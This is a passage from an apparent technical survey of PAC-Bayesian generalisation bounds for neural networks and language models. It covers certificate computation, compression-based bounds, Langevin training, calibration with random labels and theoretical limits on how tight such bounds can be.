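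Gradient-based training cannot use the 0-1 loss, because a tiny change to the weights almost never changes a predicted label, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The learner instead trains on a differentiable surrogate, usually the log loss, also called cross-entropy. To keep this loss between 0 and 1, one can raise any predicted probability below 10^(−5) to that value and divide the loss by ln(10^5), about 11.5. After training, the learner computes the certificate from the 0-1 errors. The certificate is valid despite the change of loss, because the bound holds however the learner finds the posterior.

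The binary kl bound has no explicit formula, but its gradient does. García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, obtain it by differentiating the equation that defines the bound. If p is the mean training loss and q the bound, a small step changes q in proportion to

λ × (change in p) + (change in KL), with λ = n ln( q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q)) ).

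The best Gibbs posterior for the binary kl bound has this same λ. Gradient descent on that bound therefore follows the gradient of E_ρ r + KL/λ, where λ changes during training.

### Estimating the mean training error

The certificate also needs E_ρ r(h), the mean training error over all networks in the posterior. This is another integral without a formula, but a Gaussian is easy to sample. The learner draws m networks and averages their training errors. If r̂ is this average, then with probability at least 1 − δ′ over the draws, E_ρ r(h) is at most the largest value v for which

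kl( r̂ ‖ v ) ≤ ln(1/δ′)/m.

The learner substitutes v for the mean training error in the binary kl bound. The certificate then fails with probability at most δ + δ′, where δ bounds the probability of an unrepresentative sample of data and δ′ bounds the probability of an unrepresentative sample of networks.

García-Pérez and colleagues draw 150,000 networks for each certificate. Suppose the networks' average training error is 0.170, with n = 60,000, KL/n = 0.065, δ = 0.025 and δ′ = 0.01. Correcting for sampling error raises 0.170 to 0.173 and gives a certificate of 0.334. If 0.170 were the exact mean, the certificate would be 0.330. With only 1,000 networks, the corrected error would be 0.208 and the certificate 0.375. Drawing more networks can make the part of the gap due to sampling as small as the learner likes, without new data.

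### Certificates for image classifiers

*Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) showed that this approach can work for networks with many more weights than training examples. On a two-class version of MNIST, digits 0 to 4 against 5 to 9, the bounds on the error of the random networks ranged from 0.16 to 0.22, while their actual error was near 0.03.

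*Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, by Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2021), moved to the full ten-digit problem. Their best certificates with a data-free prior were 0.3155 for a fully connected network and 0.2165 for a convolutional one. Training the prior on part of the data gave a certificate of 0.0279, though one could object that a held-out test would do as well.

In 2025, García-Pérez and colleagues returned to priors chosen without data and compared three training objectives for a fully connected network on MNIST. These were the refined Pinsker bound, the exact binary kl bound, and a new formula, p + b + √(2pb), where b is the right-hand side of the binary kl bound. The new formula is always below the refined Pinsker bound. All the certificates in the table use the exact binary kl.

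| Training objective | Mean training error | KL/n | Certificate | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refined Pinsker | 0.301 | 0.033 | 0.425 | 0.292 |
| Exact binary kl | 0.207 | 0.052 | 0.356 | 0.197 |
| New formula | 0.174 | 0.065 | 0.335 | 0.163 |

Surprisingly, training with the new formula gave a better certificate than training with the exact bound. This happened because training lowered a bound on the cross-entropy, while the certificate bounds the error rate. The mean error was about 3.5 times the rescaled cross-entropy, so the exact bound gave too little weight to mistakes. The new formula partly corrects this by putting less weight on the KL divergence. When García-Pérez and colleagues multiplied the cross-entropy by an estimate of that ratio, the exact bound gave the best certificate of the three objectives, 0.325. When they also tuned the weight of the KL term, all three reached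 0.315.

That is nearly identical to the 2021 figure. Once the balance between errors and KL divergence is right, the choice of formula hardly matters, so the remaining looseness must come from something other than the formula.

In the last row of the table, the single network with the posterior's mean weights had a test error of 0.096, but the certificate covers only the randomised predictor.

The best certificate on CIFAR-10 was 0.738, for a small convolutional network with 9,946 weights, compared with an error of 0.9 from guessing among the ten classes. A network with 315,722 weights had a certificate of 0.758. For larger models, training left the posterior at the prior, with a KL divergence of zero and a vacuous bound, because any change that reduced the errors would have raised the KL term by more.

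### Guarantees for one compressed model

Putting all the posterior weight on a single model also avoids the integrals. The complexity term is then b ln 2 for a model that takes b bits to describe, as in the Occam's razor bound. This removes the exponential weighting over rules, and the guarantee covers one fixed network.

The learner has to restrict how the network trains, or simplify it afterwards, to get a short description. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) traces the approach to Zhou and colleagues, who in 2019 measured a network's complexity by its code length. Training fewer parameters or storing each weight with fewer bits shortens the code. Lotfi and colleagues (2022) trained networks inside a low-dimensional subspace of the weights. They also used the universal prior, under which a model's probability depends on the length of the shortest program that produces it. Nobody can compute that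 length in general, but the size of any compressed file of the model gives an upper limit on it.

For example, suppose training can move a network's weights only along 10,000 random directions, generated from a short random seed, and each coordinate is stored in 2 bits. The description takes about 20,000 bits, however many weights the network has. With a million independent examples, the correction for a loss between 0 and 1 is √(20,000 ln 2/2,000,000), or about 0.083.

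Lotfi and colleagues (2024) applied the method to language models. They combined subspace training with LoRA, which changes each weight matrix only by a low-rank matrix. They also extended the bound to real-valued losses, which language models need because their usual loss is the log loss of the next token (a word or part of a word).

Finzi and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, treated each token as a data point. To keep the log loss bounded, they mix the model's predictions with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, state the main part of the bound as

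expected loss ≤ training loss + C ln V + (Σ + √2)√C.

V is the vocabulary size, Σ depends on how much the loss varies, and C is the description length times ln 2, divided by the number of training tokens. C also contains a small term for the confidence parameter.

Compressing the parameters further brings the bound closer to the training loss. "Compute-optimal" training uses about 20 tokens per parameter. If each parameter takes 4 bits, as in the 2025 paper, C is 4 ln 2/20 = 0.139. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the bound exceeds the training loss by 2.03 + 0.37Σ, so the bound on perplexity, the exponential of the loss, is at least 7.6 times the training perplexity. At 1 bit per parameter, the excess is 0.64 + 0.19Σ, and the bound on perplexity is at least 1.9 times the training perplexity.

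### A code that records what the model learned

Qiu and colleagues get close to 1 bit per parameter by describing how to train the model instead of listing its weights. Their scheme has a "student", the model that the guarantee covers, and a "teacher" that trains on real data. It repeats the following steps:

1. The student generates many candidate batches of text, using a random seed that is part of the code's fixed rules.
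2. The encoder picks one of them by a rule that makes the chosen batch a random draw from the teacher's distribution.
3. The code records the position of that batch in the list.
4. The student trains on the chosen batch.

Anyone with the starting weights, the seed and the recorded positions can repeat the student's training exactly, without the teacher or the real data. Recording a position takes little more than KL(teacher‖student) bits, so a step takes few bits when the two models' predictions are similar. The total length of the record does not depend directly on the number of parameters.

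Prequential coding, an older method, records the training data itself, compressed with the model's predictions. It therefore uses bits on every unpredictable detail of the text, including details from which the model learns nothing. In tests with 100 million parameters and 2 billion tokens, the new code used 10 to 100 times fewer bits per token.

For compute-optimal models trained on web text, with up to about a billion parameters, the resulting bounds are lower than those from 4-bit storage, even assuming that rounding the weights to 4 bits does no harm. The bounds also tighten as models grow, because larger models need fewer bits per parameter. At a fixed loss, larger models took fewer bits in total than smaller ones. When Qiu and colleagues trained for many passes over the same 100 million tokens, the bound was tightest after about one pass, after which the code length grew faster than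 the training loss fell.

The guarantee covers the student, not the teacher or a model trained in the ordinary way. Qiu and colleagues calculate the length of the code without producing it. Finding the right batch can require trying about 2^KL candidates per step, which is far too many, so they train the student directly on the teacher's samples and add up proven upper bounds on the expected message lengths. The certificate therefore relies on their further argument that the actual total length stays close to the expected total.

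A prompt is much shorter to describe than a model. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) studies bounds for choosing a prompt while the model stays fixed, and warns that an uninformative prior over prompts can make these bounds vacuous on small samples. Under a uniform prior, a prompt of 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has a complexity term of 541, which gives a square-root correction of 0.52 with 1000 examples. If a prior that favours fluent text gave each token a typical probability of e^(−3), the term would be 150 and the correction 0.27. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends such guarantees to training in which a model earns rewards for answers that a program can check.

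### Approximating the Gibbs posterior with noise

Gaussian posteriors and compressed models both replace the Gibbs posterior with something simpler. Langevin sampling tries to draw from the Gibbs posterior itself, by adding noise to gradient descent. For a normal prior centred at zero with standard deviation s, each step is

w ← w − η∇r(w) − ηw/(λs²) + √(2η/λ) ξ,

where η is the step size, r(w) is a differentiable training loss and ξ is a fresh vector of standard normal noise. The second term moves the weights towards lower loss, and the third pulls them back towards the centre of the prior. The noise keeps them from settling at a minimum. A larger λ means less noise.

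With infinitely small steps and unlimited time, the distribution of w approaches the Gibbs posterior. With finite steps it approaches something slightly different. Take a single weight whose loss and prior together pull it towards zero with force cw. Under the Gibbs posterior its variance is 1/(λc). Under the algorithm the variance v must stay the same after a step, so v = (1 − ηc)²v + 2η/λ, which gives

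v = 1 / ( λc(1 − ηc/2) ).

For ηc = 0.5, this is a third too large. Accepting or rejecting each step by a suitable rule can remove the error. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics saves time by estimating the gradient from a small batch, but this adds further error.

### A guarantee at every stage of training

How long the process takes to approach the Gibbs posterior is usually unknown. Harel and colleagues avoid the question, because their limit on the KL divergence holds at every moment of training. If training starts from the prior and the pull towards zero matches it, then with probability at least 1 − δ the gap between mean true and training error at any fixed time is at most

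√( (λL₀ + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ),

where L₀ is the average training loss of the random starting networks. The learner can calculate this before training begins.

They tested it on a two-class version of MNIST with a network of four hidden layers. The starting loss was about 0.73, close to ln 2, the loss from assigning each class probability 1/2. The last column of the table is the sum of the training error and the bound on the generalisation gap.

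| λ/n | Training error | Test error | Bound on the gap | Bound on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.107 | 0.116 | 0.105 | 0.212 |
| 0.15 | 0.050 | 0.049 | 0.234 | 0.283 |
| 0.4 | 0.028 | 0.036 | 0.381 | 0.409 |
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.028 | 0.603 | 0.619 |
| 2 | 0.009 | 0.026 | 0.853 | 0.862 |
| No noise | 0.0001 | 0.023 | above 1 | above 1 |

The lowest bound, 0.212, falls within the range that Dziugaite and Roy reported in 2017, even though the network was not trained to minimise it. But obtaining this bound requires so much noise that the test error is 0.116, about five times the error without noise. On a two-class version of SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the best risk bound was 0.134, with a test error of 0.103.

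The theorem behind the formula describes a continuous process, but the experiments used finite steps on small batches, so the figures are not strictly guaranteed to hold for these networks.

This guarantee requires λ to be at most of order n, so it matters whether training still succeeds with that much noise. Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026) prove in *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* that Langevin training of a wide enough network reduces the squared loss exponentially fast to a floor. Their theorem requires λ to be at least of order n/κ, where κ is a constant that measures how well the network distinguishes the training inputs (λ₁ in their notation). The floor includes a term of order n/(κλ), so it is low only when λ is well above n/κ, where Harel and colleagues' bound becomes vacuous.

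When λ is of order n, the required width also grows at least as fast as n², up to logarithmic factors. For 60,000 images, that means billions of units per layer unless the unstated constant is very small. In Harel and colleagues' experiment, networks with layers of at most 256 units reached a training error of 0.016 at λ = n, so training can succeed far outside these conditions, at least for classification.

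### Bounds from the whole curve of training errors

Maurer and colleagues aim at larger λ, where the formula above is vacuous. They use the fact that the area under the curve of training loss against λ determines the KL divergence of the Gibbs posterior. They also show how this area improves on Harel and colleagues' limit when training has come part of the way. If a fraction θ of the initial divergence from the Gibbs posterior remains, the KL divergence from the prior is at most

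θ λL₀ + (1 − θ) × (area from 0 to λ).

At the start, θ is 1 and the bound equals that of Harel and colleagues. As the process converges, the bound approaches the area under the loss curve, which is much smaller if the loss falls early.

The area was estimated by running Langevin training at values of λ from 0 to 64,000, with 8,000 training examples. On two-class MNIST with true labels, the training error fell from 0.50 at λ = 0 to 0.17 at λ = 500 and 0.10 at λ = 1000. With random labels, the same network's training error reached about 0.1 only at λ = 64,000. The areas, and therefore the bounds, differ greatly.

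A rigorous bound would have to add the distance between each run and the Gibbs posterior it approximates. The known limits on this distance grow with the step size and the number of weights. Even if the unknown constants in these limits were all 1, the smallest network, with 392,500 weights, would need a step size of about 3 × 10^(−7), whereas the experiments used 0.005 or 0.01.

### Calibration on random labels

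Maurer and colleagues instead correct the area by training on random two-class labels, for which the true error is always 1/2. They estimate the area for these labels and find the smallest factor by which they can multiply it while keeping the bound at least 1/2 at every λ in the series. They then multiply the area for the true labels by the same factor.

| Data and network | Calibration factor | Test error | Calibrated bound |
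|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two hidden layers | 0.77 | 0.050 | 0.086 |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 (convolutional) | 0.08 | 0.032 | 0.038 |
| CIFAR-10, two hidden layers | 0.89 | 0.172 | 0.227 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 (convolutional) | 0.18 | 0.090 | 0.203 |

The CIFAR-10 task is to tell animals from vehicles. The calibrated bounds were above the test error in every case tested, and the factor barely changed over ten random seeds. The bounds at λ = 1000 also ranked the networks in the same order as their test errors at λ = 64,000, which could help in choosing between models.

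All the factors are below 1, so calibration always lowers the bound. The effect is large for LeNet-5. If its training error was zero, removing the factor of 0.08 would raise the bound from 0.038 to about 0.37.

The method assumes that the KL divergences for true and random labels have the same ratio as the two estimated areas. Maurer and colleagues sketch an argument for this in linear regression at very large λ, but have no proof for neural networks. The method also assumes that the PAC-Bayesian bound is tight for random labels. A valid bound must be at least 1/2 for random labels, but this only implies a minimum value for the real KL divergence. Calibration sets the factor so that the corrected area just reaches this minimum, and the real divergence could be much larger.

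The minimum is not very informative for a network that fits random labels badly. With 8,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the minimum is about 2,900 for a network that errs on 10% of the random labels, but only about 150 for one that errs on 40%. LeNet-5 fit random labels relatively poorly, which may be why its factor is so small.

For the full ten-digit MNIST problem, Maurer and colleagues compare their figures with the 2021 certificates of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues. All priors in this comparison are independent of the data.

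| Network | Method | Test error | Bound | Rigorous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, lowest bound | 0.092 | 0.316 | Yes |
| Fully connected | Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, lowest test error | 0.029 | 0.552 | Yes |
| Fully connected | Maurer and colleagues | 0.034 | 0.247 | No |
| Convolutional | Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, lowest bound | 0.051 | 0.217 | Yes |
| Convolutional | Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, lowest test error | 0.015 | 0.365 | Yes |
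| Convolutional | Maurer and colleagues | 0.018 | 0.2025 | No |

With rigorous certificates, the learner has to choose between a low bound and a low test error. The calibrated bounds are lower, with test error close to the best, but they are estimates and could be too low. It is also unclear how the calibration applies to the ten-digit task, because the paper states its target only for two classes, and random labels in ten equally common classes give an error of 0.9.

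## Where the bounds are loose and where they cannot work

On the full MNIST problem, the lowest rigorous certificates with data-free priors were three to four times the networks' test error. This looseness can come from the inequality that compares empirical and true risk, from a prior that is far from the learner's posteriors, or from the KL divergence itself, which is sometimes large even for learners that generalise well.

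### The limit on better inequalities

Most of the bounds so far follow from one general theorem, in which the learner chooses a convex function D(p, q) to compare the mean training error p with the Gibbs risk q. Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues ask in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* how much a better D could gain. They prove that for every D, the theorem's upper limit on the Gibbs risk is at least the largest q with

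kl(p‖q) ≤ ( KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) ) / n.

This is the binary kl bound without its ln(2√n) term.

The reason is that a steeper D also raises the term ln M in the theorem. Here M is the average of exp(n D(r(h), R(h))) over samples, for the true risk that makes it largest. A convex function lies above its tangents. If c is the slope of the tangent to D(·, q) at p, then replacing D with this tangent for a rule with true risk q gives

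(ln M)/n ≥ D(p, q) − [ cp − ln(1 − q + q e^c) ].

The bracket is at most kl(p‖q), by the Donsker–Varadhan formula for two Bernoulli distributions. So if D exceeds the binary kl at any point, (ln M)/n is at least as large as the excess and cancels the gain.

For the 100 rules at λ = 100, the limit is 0.147. The binary kl bound is 0.160, and Catoni's bound with a well-guessed λ is 0.149, so a better D could barely tighten the bound.

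However, the learner has to choose D before seeing the sample, and one D may not suit every sample. Foong and colleagues give an example in which the mean training error is always 1/2 and the KL divergence is 1 or 100 with equal probability. For n = 30 and δ = 0.1, Catoni's bound with the best single λ averages 0.943, the binary kl bound averages 0.887, and the limit is 0.861. The paper prints 0.836 for the binary kl bound, which is below the limit, but its formula gives 0.887. Nobody knows whether some D always attains the limit on average.

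Hellström and Guedj extend the question to other kinds of loss in *Comparing Comparators in Generalization Bounds* (2023). They show that if a known family of distributions bounds the exponential moments of the losses, the best D is the convex conjugate of that family's log exponential moment. This is the binary kl for coin flips and (q − p)²/(2σ²) for sub-Gaussian losses, so the standard choices were already close to optimal.

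### Small samples and the held-out test

Even the limit is looser than the best held-out bound. When the posterior equals the prior, the limit reduces to the Chernoff bound, the held-out bound used earlier in the comparison with trained priors. For the 0-1 loss and a single fixed rule, the binomial tail bound is tighter. It is the largest error rate at which the probability of making no more test errors than were observed is at least δ. The table shows the three bounds for 18 test examples and δ = 0.1.

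| Bound | No errors | One error |
|---|---|---|
| Binomial tail | 0.120 | 0.199 |
| Chernoff | 0.120 | 0.244 |
| Binary kl, posterior equal to the prior | 0.204 | 0.332 |

PAC-Bayesian bounds might still be tighter than held-out bounds on small samples, because a held-out test uses examples that the learner needs for training. Foong and colleagues tested this on artificial problems with 30 or 60 points on a line, labelled by the sign of a smooth random function. They trained neural networks on 80,000 such problems to turn a data set into a prior and a posterior that make the bound as low as possible. They also tuned λ and D, and trained a separate network for the held-out bounds, then compared the bounds on 1,024 new problems.

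When 40% of each data set was used to choose the prior, Catoni's bound and the bound with a learned D were slightly lower than any Chernoff bound. The binomial tail bound, with 40% of the data for training and 60% for testing, was the lowest of all, but its predictor had about twice the true risk of the PAC-Bayesian one. On samples this small, a learner may have to choose between a lower bound and a predictor with lower true risk.

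The experiment gives both methods an advantage they would lack in practice, where nobody has thousands of similar problems on which to tune a bound. But Catoni's bound, the learned D and the theoretical limit gave nearly identical results, which shows that the inequality is not the main obstacle.

### An exact gap to compare with the bound

Comparing bounds with each other doesn't show how far they are from the true generalisation gap. For a Gibbs posterior, we can measure this using the exact formula that Aminian and colleagues proved, which also appears in the discussion of priors. The expected gap equals the symmetrised KL information (the mutual information plus the reverse divergence) divided by λ. Their theorem requires only a non-negative loss and holds even if the examples depend on one another.

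The derivation starts from the log density of the posterior, ln π(h) − λ r(h) − ln Z. The symmetrised information is the average of this log density over rules paired with the sample used to draw them, minus its average over rules paired with an independent sample. The terms in π and Z have the same average in both cases and cancel, which leaves λ times the gap.

Their example is the estimation of a mean. A rule is a number w with loss (w − z)², the examples z have mean μ and variance σ², and the prior is normal with variance s². The Gibbs posterior is then normal, with variance s²/(1 + 2λs²). Its mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the sample average, with weight κ = 2λs²/(1 + 2λs²) on the latter. The symmetrised information is the variance of the posterior mean over samples, κ²σ²/n, divided by the variance of the posterior, κ/(2λ). Dividing by λ gives

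expected gap = 2κσ²/n.

When n = 1000, σ = s = 1 and λ = 500, the Gibbs posterior is the Bayesian posterior for normal data, and the exact gap is 0.0020.

For comparison, the PAC-Bayesian argument with Jensen's inequality in place of Markov's gives, for every t > 0,

expected gap ≤ ( E_S KL(ρ_S‖π) + ln E_π E_S exp( t(R(w) − r(w)) ) ) / t.

The table gives this bound with the best t, for normal data and a prior centred at the true mean. The second row uses the difference in loss between w and the best rule, μ, in the exponential, as in the proof of the fast rate. Using this difference removes noise that all the rules share, and it leaves the expected gap unchanged because a fixed rule has an expected gap of zero.

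| | Prior with variance 1 | Average posterior as prior |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of each rule | 0.276 | 0.037 |
| Difference in loss from the best rule | 0.266 | 0.0027 |

The plain bound is about 140 times the exact gap. Improving only the prior reduces it to 18 times the gap, and improving only the inequality barely helps. With both improvements, the bound is 34% too large. The learner could not compute the improved versions because they depend on the unknown mean, but they show that the KL divergence loosens the bound only slightly in this case. Its expected value under the wide prior is 2.96, of which 2.61 comes from the choice of prior and 0.35 is mutual information.

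The bounds become loose when λ is very large. The exact gap never exceeds 2σ²/n, but the mutual information grows without limit, like ½ ln λ. If λ is a million times larger, the exact gap is still 0.0020, while the best of the four bounds rises from 0.0027 to 0.017. The KL divergence grows because the chosen rule gets ever closer to the sample average, but this extra precision does not harm prediction.

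### A learnable problem with no useful bound

For some problems, no choice of prior or inequality can make up for this defect. *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (Livni and Moran, 2020) proves this for thresholds on a line, one of the easiest classes in learning theory. A threshold k labels x as −1 if x ≤ k and as +1 otherwise. Suppose some threshold labels every example correctly. Whatever the distribution of x, a learner who picks any threshold that fits a sample of n examples has a true risk above 1/4 with probability at most 2 × 0.75ⁿ. For n = 50, that is about one in a million.

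Their theorem concerns thresholds on the whole numbers from 1 to N. Let n and N be greater than 1, let γ lie between 0 and 1, and define

Φ = ln ln … ln N / (10n/γ)^(3n), with n logarithms in a row.

For every algorithm that turns samples of size n into posteriors, there is a distribution of examples, which some threshold labels without error, such that for every prior π, with probability at least 1/16 over the sample, at least one of these holds:

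- KL(ρ_S‖π) is at least of order (γ²/n²) ln(Φ/n), up to logarithmic factors.
- The Gibbs risk exceeds 1/2 − γ − n/Φ.

Because Φ grows without limit as N grows, a corollary extends the result to thresholds on all the natural numbers. For every algorithm, every n and every K, there is such a distribution for which, whatever the prior, the probability is again at least 1/16 that the KL divergence exceeds K or the Gibbs risk exceeds 1/4.

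The prior comes last in these statements, so even a prior built from full knowledge of the distribution does not help. The algorithm has to come first, because the statements would fail if it could be chosen to suit the distribution. If the learner knew the distribution of x, a list of about 1/ε thresholds would contain one with error at most of order ε, and a uniform prior on that list would keep the KL divergence near ln(1/ε). Each distribution therefore has some algorithm with a good bound, but no single algorithm has a good bound for all distributions.

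The proof has to construct a bad distribution for each algorithm. It uses Ramsey theory, which shows that any large enough structure contains regular patterns. For any algorithm, there is therefore a large set of numbers on which the probability that the posterior labels x as +1 depends almost entirely on the order and labels of the sample and on where x falls in that order. The actual sizes of the numbers hardly matter. The bad distribution draws x uniformly from this set and places the true threshold in the middle.

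An algorithm that predicts well must mostly answer −1 on the left and +1 on the right. As x moves past the n sample points, the probability of +1 therefore has to jump by at least about 1/n at one of them. If that point moves within the interval between its neighbours while the others stay fixed, the order of the sample does not change, so the jump moves with the point. Each position in the interval thus gives a noticeably different posterior, and a single prior has to be close to most of them.

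In the simplest case, the posterior puts all its weight on the threshold at the moving point. With a million possible positions, any prior gives at least half of them a probability of at most two in a million, so the KL divergence for those positions is at least 13.1. Livni and Moran's lemma extends this argument to posteriors with only a small jump. Repeated draws from such a posterior show where the jump is, and taking n independent draws from both the posterior and the prior multiplies the KL divergence by n.

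The NeurIPS meta-review of *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (2020) records the objection that the paper states its result for an old and loose PAC-Bayesian bound, and the reply that Seeger's binary kl bound can fail too. The reply is right, because the KL divergence itself is large in the theorem, which makes the binary kl bound vacuous.

The size of N is a more serious limitation. Livni and Moran call the mild dependence on N perhaps the biggest caveat of their result. With only two examples and γ = 1/4, the denominator of Φ is 80⁶, or about 2.6 × 10¹¹, so Φ exceeds 1 only if N is larger than e raised to the power e^(2.6 × 10¹¹). Numbers in a computer are far smaller. For 64-bit inputs, the KL divergence is 44.4 if the prior is uniform on all 2⁶⁴ thresholds and the posterior puts all its mass on one that fits the sample. For n = 1000 and δ = 0.05, the binary kl bound is then 0.050.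 The direct argument for thresholds gives 0.0037, so the PAC-Bayesian bound is loose but useful.

### A prior that may depend on a doubled sample

*PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information* (Grünwald, Steinke and Zakynthinou, 2021) avoids the impossibility result by allowing a larger family of priors. It pairs each of the n training examples with an example from a hypothetical "ghost" sample. The prior may depend on all n pairs, but not on which member of each pair is the training example.

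This is legitimate because, once the pairs are fixed, a fair coin could decide which member of each pair goes into training. For a fixed rule, the ghost error minus the training error is then an average of n independent terms, each with mean zero and size at most 1. The prior does not depend on the coin flips, so the usual proof goes through with the coin flips as the random data. Let K be the expected KL divergence from such a prior. In its simplest form, the result is

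expected gap ≤ √(2K/n).

Suppose the learner places the threshold at the largest training input labelled −1, or below all the inputs if none has that label. The pairs then determine at most 2n + 1 candidates for the threshold. A uniform prior on these candidates gives K = ln(2n + 1), which is 7.6 for n = 1000, so the expected gap is at most 0.123 for every N and every distribution.

Grünwald and colleagues prove that, for a class with VC dimension d, some learner that minimises the training error has a KL term of at most d ln(2n). The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the class's rules can label in every possible way, and it is 1 for thresholds. Under the Bernstein condition, the bound also improves from the slow rate towards the fast one. In the threshold problem without label noise, the bound is of order (ln n)/n.

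The new bounds also cover learners that return a single rule from a continuous class. A fixed set of n pairs allows only 2ⁿ training samples, so a deterministic learner has at most 2ⁿ possible outputs and K is at most n ln 2. This limit is finite but too large to be useful unless many samples give the same output or a good prior favours some of the outputs.

So Livni and Moran's theorem still holds for ordinary priors, but it does not rule out every PAC-Bayes-style argument. The repair also has limits. *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods* (2022) studies gradient descent with the usual Gaussian noise added to the final weights, and constructs convex problems where the classical bound with the average posterior as its prior fails, and so does a bound with a doubled sample.

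### Certifying and explaining

A tight bound, like a held-out test, may not explain why a predictor works. Even the exact formula for the Gibbs posterior's expected generalisation error does not explain why the symmetrised information is small on one problem and large on another.

Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues make this point in *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*. They consider bounds that depend on the posterior only through its mean training error and a divergence from the prior, as most do. The lowest value of such a bound, like Z, depends only on how the prior distributes probability over training errors, so the bound can explain generalisation only through the prior.

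They are especially critical of priors trained on part of the data. The small variances that make these bounds tight also keep the posterior almost equal to the prior, so they call this approach "an unduly complex way to get test bounds".

A PAC-Bayesian bound can be well below the prior's mean training error. Suppose there are 500 examples and two rules with equal prior weight, one that makes no training errors and one that errs half the time. With δ = 0.05 and λ = 100, the bound for the Gibbs posterior is 0.062. The prior's mean training error is 0.25, so no test of the prior could give such a low figure. The bound explains why choosing between these rules adds so little to it, but not why one of them fits the data.

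With a prior chosen without data, the same explanation can apply to neural networks. Explaining why a trained network predicts well then means explaining how much prior probability lies on networks that fit the data. This is progress because no such prior can give a low bound for typical random labels, so a low bound shows that the network's architecture and the data suit each other. PAC-Bayesian theory does not explain why they do, and Picard-Weibel and colleagues argue that this requires further theory about the predictors.

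Some bounds help explain why a predictor generalises but do not certify its risk. For example, Maurer's bound in *Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm with high probability at low temperatures* supports the earlier argument about prior mass and wide minima, but Maurer concedes that the bound seems impossible to compute.

Other results suggest that no explanation of this type can be complete. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019) constructs high-dimensional problems where a PAC-Bayesian bound for a single rule is close to 1, even though the rule generalises almost perfectly. For example, if the generalisation gap is at most 0.01, the bound is at least 0.965.

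*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) proves more generally that, for models with many more parameters than examples, no bound computed only from the training set and the learned rule can be close to the true risk for every algorithm and every distribution. The same training set and rule can arise under one distribution where the rule predicts new examples correctly and another where it does not, and the bound has the same value in both cases. If an algorithm is accurate on certain distributions, even a bound that also takes the algorithm into account cannot be tight for it on all of them.

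A bound can still be tight on natural images, but the explanation must then include some fact about those images. An ordinary PAC-Bayesian bound can include such a fact only through its prior and the training errors.

*Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) still describes the best bounds for neural networks as significantly weaker than estimates from a held-out test. When a bound is used to explain generalisation, its exact value matters less than whether it changes when generalisation does. Two 2026 results described earlier do well by this standard. Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil's estimated areas, though not rigorous, distinguish true labels from random ones, and Qiu and colleagues' bounds for specially trained language models tighten as the models grow.
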